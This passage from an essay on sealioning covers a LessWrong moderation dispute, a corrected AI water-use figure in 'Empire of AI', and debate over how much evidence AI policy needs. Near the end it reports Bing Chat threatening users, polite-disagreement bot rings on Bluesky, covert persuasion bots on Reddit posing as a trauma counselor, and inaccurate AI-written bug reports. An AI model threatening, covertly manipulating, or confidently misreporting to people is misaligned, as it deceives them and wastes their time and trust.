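Habryka says the moderators had encouraged authors to use this tool, and that Achmiz responded by claiming that anyone who used it was acting in bad faith and deserved social punishment. Achmiz denies calling for anyone to be punished and says he only argued for his views. Davis finds no sign that Achmiz tried to get around the bans with other accounts. Achmiz had used his own page to say he could no longer reply, to post a comment the software had blocked, and to answer people who were discussing him.

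In the comic, the sea lion keeps pressing the couple after they tell it to leave. Achmiz stayed out of the comment sections that authors had banned him from but kept talking about some of those authors elsewhere. A ban can therefore have social consequences for the author, and Habryka is right that some authors will hesitate to use one. But stopping him would have meant protecting authors from criticism on other people's pages as well as their own.

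The milder remedy of author bans was also never fully tried. One commenter who objected to Achmiz's style under Davis's post hadn't known that authors could ban people. Achmiz suggested other measures, including a proper ignore function and separate sections with different standards of rigor. Anna Salamon, who used to run the Center for Applied Rationality, proposed banning him from everyone's posts by default and letting authors invite him back, which would have spared them from having to ban him publicly.

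### Did he drive authors away?

Habryka says in a footnote that many top authors gave Achmiz as a top reason for not wanting to post or comment. In June 2025 he named some of the authors he believed Achmiz had discouraged, and Davis checked two of the names. Scott Alexander told Davis he had heard that Achmiz was confrontational but had "no direct opinion on him" and couldn't remember any personal experience. Habryka recalled discussing Achmiz with Alexander around 2019. When Davis asked again in May 2026, Alexander said he didn't remember the conversation and basically trusted Habryka.

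The other was Jacob Falkovich. In 2018 he wrote that Achmiz's comments had struck him as disagreeable, but that his view became positive once he learned that Achmiz was disagreeable on purpose. His own words don't support listing him as a discouraged author seven years later.

Other authors did complain. Sabien told Achmiz in 2023 that he had kept an essay off LessWrong because of him. Davis lists four more who had publicly criticized Achmiz's effect on the site, though two of them had reservations about a sitewide ban or preferred to let individual authors ban him. Arnold reported in 2023 that he recalled complaints from seven established users outside the moderation team, one of whom cited Achmiz as the reason for leaving. Those complaints were private, so outsiders can't check them. Habryka says he would have made the same decision without any complaints from prominent authors.

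### What were they really arguing about?

In the discussion under Davis's post, Habryka denied that he had banned Achmiz for hurting people's feelings and said he would never describe the problem that way. Vaniver, a board member of the organization that runs LessWrong, said the dispute was about how to weigh the downsides of criticism. He thought Davis and Achmiz gave no weight to some of them, while the moderators believed a forum had to count them. Davis replied that he didn't think criticism had literally no downside. He wanted a culture that taught people to welcome criticism even when it was hard to take, and he feared that talk of downsides would become an excuse not to try.

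Salamon, who had found Achmiz's comments helpful on the whole, offered a different explanation. People often use an idea that works for them before they can define it. A friendly listener can get the gist from a rough description, but a critic who asks for a definition may treat that description as if the idea depended on it. The author, caught off guard, then tries to defend wording that was meant only as a hint. She thought there would have been less trouble if Achmiz had said from the start that he doubted the idea. Authors could then have admitted that they couldn't derive it from first principles but found it useful anyway.

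## When is a demand for evidence about AI a way to avoid the argument?

Few named people are on record accusing an opponent of sealioning in an argument about AI. Critics of the industry, its defenders and people worried about AI risk complain that the other side can't be reasoned with, but they mostly use other words.

The technology writer Audrey Watters, responding to an essay on how to argue with an "AI booster," said she was "not interested in arguing with these people" and compared them to addicts or cultists. Carrigan, who admires her other work, quotes her in *The ugly pathologisation of ‘AI boosters’* and dislikes seeing opponents treated as sick. Watters is free to decline the argument, but comparing boosters to addicts is a claim about why they think as they do, and that claim needs evidence. Defenders of AI make similar claims about its critics. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Why the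 AI Water Issue Has Nothing to Do With Water* argues that no amount of evidence will stop critics of AI's water use from repeating themselves.

The complaint from people worried about AI risk is closer to sealioning because it concerns what someone will accept as evidence. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) answered critics who say their work will destroy the world in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum then objected to the insistence that only empirical evidence would count. Some people argue that dangerous AI behavior won't appear until it is too late to stop, so anyone who accepts only observed cases has ruled out their argument in advance. But nobody can check a claim if no observation could count against it.

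### The thousandfold error

The dispute over AI's water use shows what asking for a source can achieve. In October 2025 Andy Masley, who ran an effective altruism group in Washington, D.C., published *The AI water issue is fake*, an essay arguing that AI uses little water compared with other industries. He estimates that data centers accounted for about 0.2 percent of the freshwater the United States consumed in 2023, including the water used to generate their electricity, and attributes roughly a fifth of that to AI.

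In November, Masley examined a claim in *Empire of AI*, a bestselling book by the journalist Karen Hao, that a data center Google proposed in Cerrillos, Chile, could use more than a thousand times as much water as the area's roughly 88,000 residents. In *Empire of AI is wildly misleading*, he divided Hao's figure for the residents' water use by the number of residents and got less than a fifth of a liter each per day. An adult needs to drink at least two liters. He suspected that someone had recorded cubic meters as liters, which would make the residents' use look a thousand times too small.

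Hao replied in the comments that her figure came from the municipal water service's answer to a freedom of information request. It had seemed strange to her too, and before publication a Chilean colleague had asked the service whether the units were wrong. The service never answered, so they consulted local journalists and organizations, who backed the number. After Masley's post, Hao had her colleague ask again, and said she would go to the office in person if necessary.

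On December 17, Hao (2025) published a correction. The document had mistakenly used liters instead of cubic meters. With the right units, the data center could use about 1.05 times as much water as the residents. Hao also changed a sentence saying that AI could "consume" 1.1 to 1.7 trillion gallons of water a year by 2027. That range was for withdrawals, which include water that power plants take in and then return. Masley had pointed out that the same study estimated consumption at about a tenth of that amount. Hao thanked him, and he praised her for dealing with the errors directly.

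### What did the correction leave open?

Hao's new comparison assumes that the data center would draw its permitted maximum, 169 liters a second, all year. Masley thinks normal use would be far lower. Google's data centers in The Dalles, Oregon, had the same daily limit and used about 20 percent of it. Masley estimates that the Chilean site would have added about 3 percent to demand on a water system serving 650,000 people. Hao answers that there is no agreed amount by which to reduce the estimate for a proposed site, and that companies can ask for more water later. Amazon requested a 48 percent increase for three data centers in Spain.

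A water utility has to plan for maximum use, even though Masley is right that the maximum is a poor guide to a year's use. Han, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* that a data center's use on its busiest day is often six times its daily average, and sometimes more than ten times. They estimate that American data centers could need 697 to 1,451 million gallons a day of new capacity through 2030 if they stay as water-intensive as in 2024. For comparison, New York City's supply averages about 1,000 million gallons a day. In Newton County, Georgia, where a new data center requested 6 million gallons a day, a water authority representative said "we just don't have the water." Masley names the same county as the only place he has found where data centers seem to have helped raise water costs.

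Researchers who spoke to WIRED (2025) also thought location mattered. Fengqi You of Cornell saw no nationwide crisis but expected big problems in places already short of water. The article's writer, Molly Taft, noted that even the corrected figure was large for a country nearing its fifteenth straight year of drought. Google had already halted the project in 2024, after a court told it to reconsider the effects of climate change on the aquifer.

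Another reply is that even a small amount of water is wasted if it is used for something worthless. In *AI and the Water Wasting Machine*, Boyd (2026) imagines a machine that uses water to spin a wheel connected to nothing. Someone who thinks AI is worthless can accept all of Masley's figures and still object to its water use, so their persistence doesn't show the immunity to facts that The Algorithmic Bridge describes. But they would have no reason to keep quoting inflated figures, and would need to argue that AI is worthless.

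### Was Masley a sea lion?

Masley's request made work for Hao and her colleague, but he had already done a good deal himself. He looked up local water use, showed why her number was impossible and suggested an explanation that she could check. He posted this on his own blog and accepted the answer when it came. He also didn't put on the politeness typical of sealioning, and called the error "ridiculous."

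He would have been sealioning if he had written to Hao every morning after the correction, politely asking whether she had any evidence that data centers use much water. A few hundred of his readers could have worn her down just as much if each had asked her once for the Cerrillos document.

Hao owed an answer about that number because she had published it in a bestselling book and readers were relying on it, but she didn't owe Masley a debate about everything else. Without accusing him of anything, she told him that most of his criticisms came from philosophical differences, that she had explained her position in the book, and that she wouldn't repeat it.

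Masley now has many readers too. In Bateman and Masley (2026), a podcast interview, the host calls him the "most influential debunker of data center myths." His estimate for Chile also contains a slip. He converts 3.8 million liters a day into 1.77 billion a year, but the correct figure is about 1.39 billion. The slip hardly matters, since both figures round to 3 percent of the system's supply, but a reader who pointed it out would be doing for Masley what he did for Hao.

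### Can asking for evidence delay a law?

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell argue that governments can make evidence about AI harder to get by demanding too much of it before they regulate. They don't call this sealioning.

One of their reasons is that companies control much of the evidence. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft patched the problems but never published a report on their causes. Other harms are hard to study in a laboratory or have no precedent. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine missions before the 1986 disaster, and that record helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings.

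Casper and colleagues also compare AI with tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. In each case, they say, industry interests promoted biased science and insisted that there wasn't enough evidence to act. They print three quotations without names and invite readers to guess which is about AI. One is from a doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965, another is from a 1990 paper opposing action on climate change, and the third is from a 2024 letter in which members of Congress criticized a California AI bill.

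The quotations sound alike, but people opposing a rule against an imaginary danger would sound like that too. The danger was real in all four historical cases. Judging how often demands for evidence do harm would also require counting the bad rules they prevented.

Casper and colleagues' proposal doesn't depend on the comparison. They distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with AI, from process rules, which govern how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because requiring companies to register advanced systems, report serious incidents and submit to outside risk assessments would produce the missing evidence. They expect the burden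 to be fairly light, since leading developers have already promised some of this.

Casper and colleagues' targets include a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors, who wanted any "highly committal policy" to address risks that meet a high standard of evidence. They complain that five of the article's seventeen authors had industry ties that it didn't disclose.

Bommasani and a larger group made a fuller case in July 2025, this time listing several company ties. They argue that policy should rest on scientific understanding rather than hype, and should focus on the risk AI adds beyond what people can already do with tools such as search engines. This would help governments see which risks are new and where to intervene. They also warn that tobacco and fossil fuel companies used doubt to prevent action. They want governments to encourage testing before release, make companies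 disclose more about their safety practices, and protect outside researchers from legal threats. The two groups therefore agree on much of what governments should do first, but they may still disagree about how much evidence a government needs before it restricts what companies can build.

Sealioning takes up one person's evening, while a demand for evidence in this dispute delays a rule, which harms the people the rule would have protected if the danger is real. The demand may also be sincere, and weighing evidence is part of a legislator's job. But supporters of a law can't walk away as easily as Dana, who complained about the number 12 bus and could stop answering Tom without losing much. If the supporters stop answering, the law probably won't pass, and their opponents win without having to show that the danger is small.

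It still helps to ask what would change the other side's mind. If a company says there is too little evidence that its systems cause harm, a legislator can ask whether it would support a duty to report incidents. The company might have good objections to the details, but if it opposes every means of collecting the evidence, it is setting a standard that nobody else can meet, even if its doubts are sincere.

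### What happens when asking costs nothing?

In December 2024, automated accounts on the social network Bluesky were replying to strangers' posts with polite disagreement. The programmer Simon Willison's *A polite disagreement bot ring is flooding Bluesky* describes this as an attempt to goad people into continuing an argument. He couldn't tell what the operators gained, since Bluesky offered no way to make money from a following. The user rahaeli suspected that someone was developing the bots to rent out. One bot leaked part of its instructions, which called for "a clear and respectful disagreement" under 300 characters. When a person wanted time to think about a pardon, the suggested reply said this showed a lack of preparation and critical thinking.

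That reply doesn't ask for evidence, so it isn't sealioning in the strict sense, but an operator could change the bot's instructions in seconds so that it did. Other bots have argued with people who didn't know they were talking to software. According to 404 Media's *Generative AI*, researchers secretly ran a persuasion experiment on Reddit users, using bots that posed as, among others, a trauma counselor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The bots were meant to persuade people, not exhaust them, but these users hadn't agreed to take part either.

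Arguing with software can be welcome when the user has chosen it. *Toward Reasonable Parrots* (2025) proposes language models that argue with users to exercise the users' critical thinking, following principles of relevance, responsibility and freedom.

Unwanted questions become a much bigger problem when software writes them. Oliver Habryka guesses that an hour of one person's questions takes five hours to answer. A program that writes one question a second produces 3,600 in an hour. If each takes ten minutes to answer, the target needs 600 hours. If the target uses AI to draft the answers and spends two minutes checking each one, the work takes 120 hours.

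A person asked for evidence could let AI reply without checking what it wrote. That would save her time, but she would be putting her name to claims she hadn't read, and the asker could use any mistake against her. AI is more useful for repeated questions, where it can find an answer she has already written and link to it.

AI can also make more work for people when nobody means harm. In May 2026 the programmer Armin Ronacher, quoted by Willison (2026), complained about AI-written problem reports for a software project called Pi. Each contained a real problem, but the AI had buried it under confident and often inaccurate guesses about the cause. Ronacher wanted people to report only what they had seen: the command they ran, what they expected, what happened instead, and the exact error. Such reports are quicker to read, and a maintainer can often test them by running the same command.
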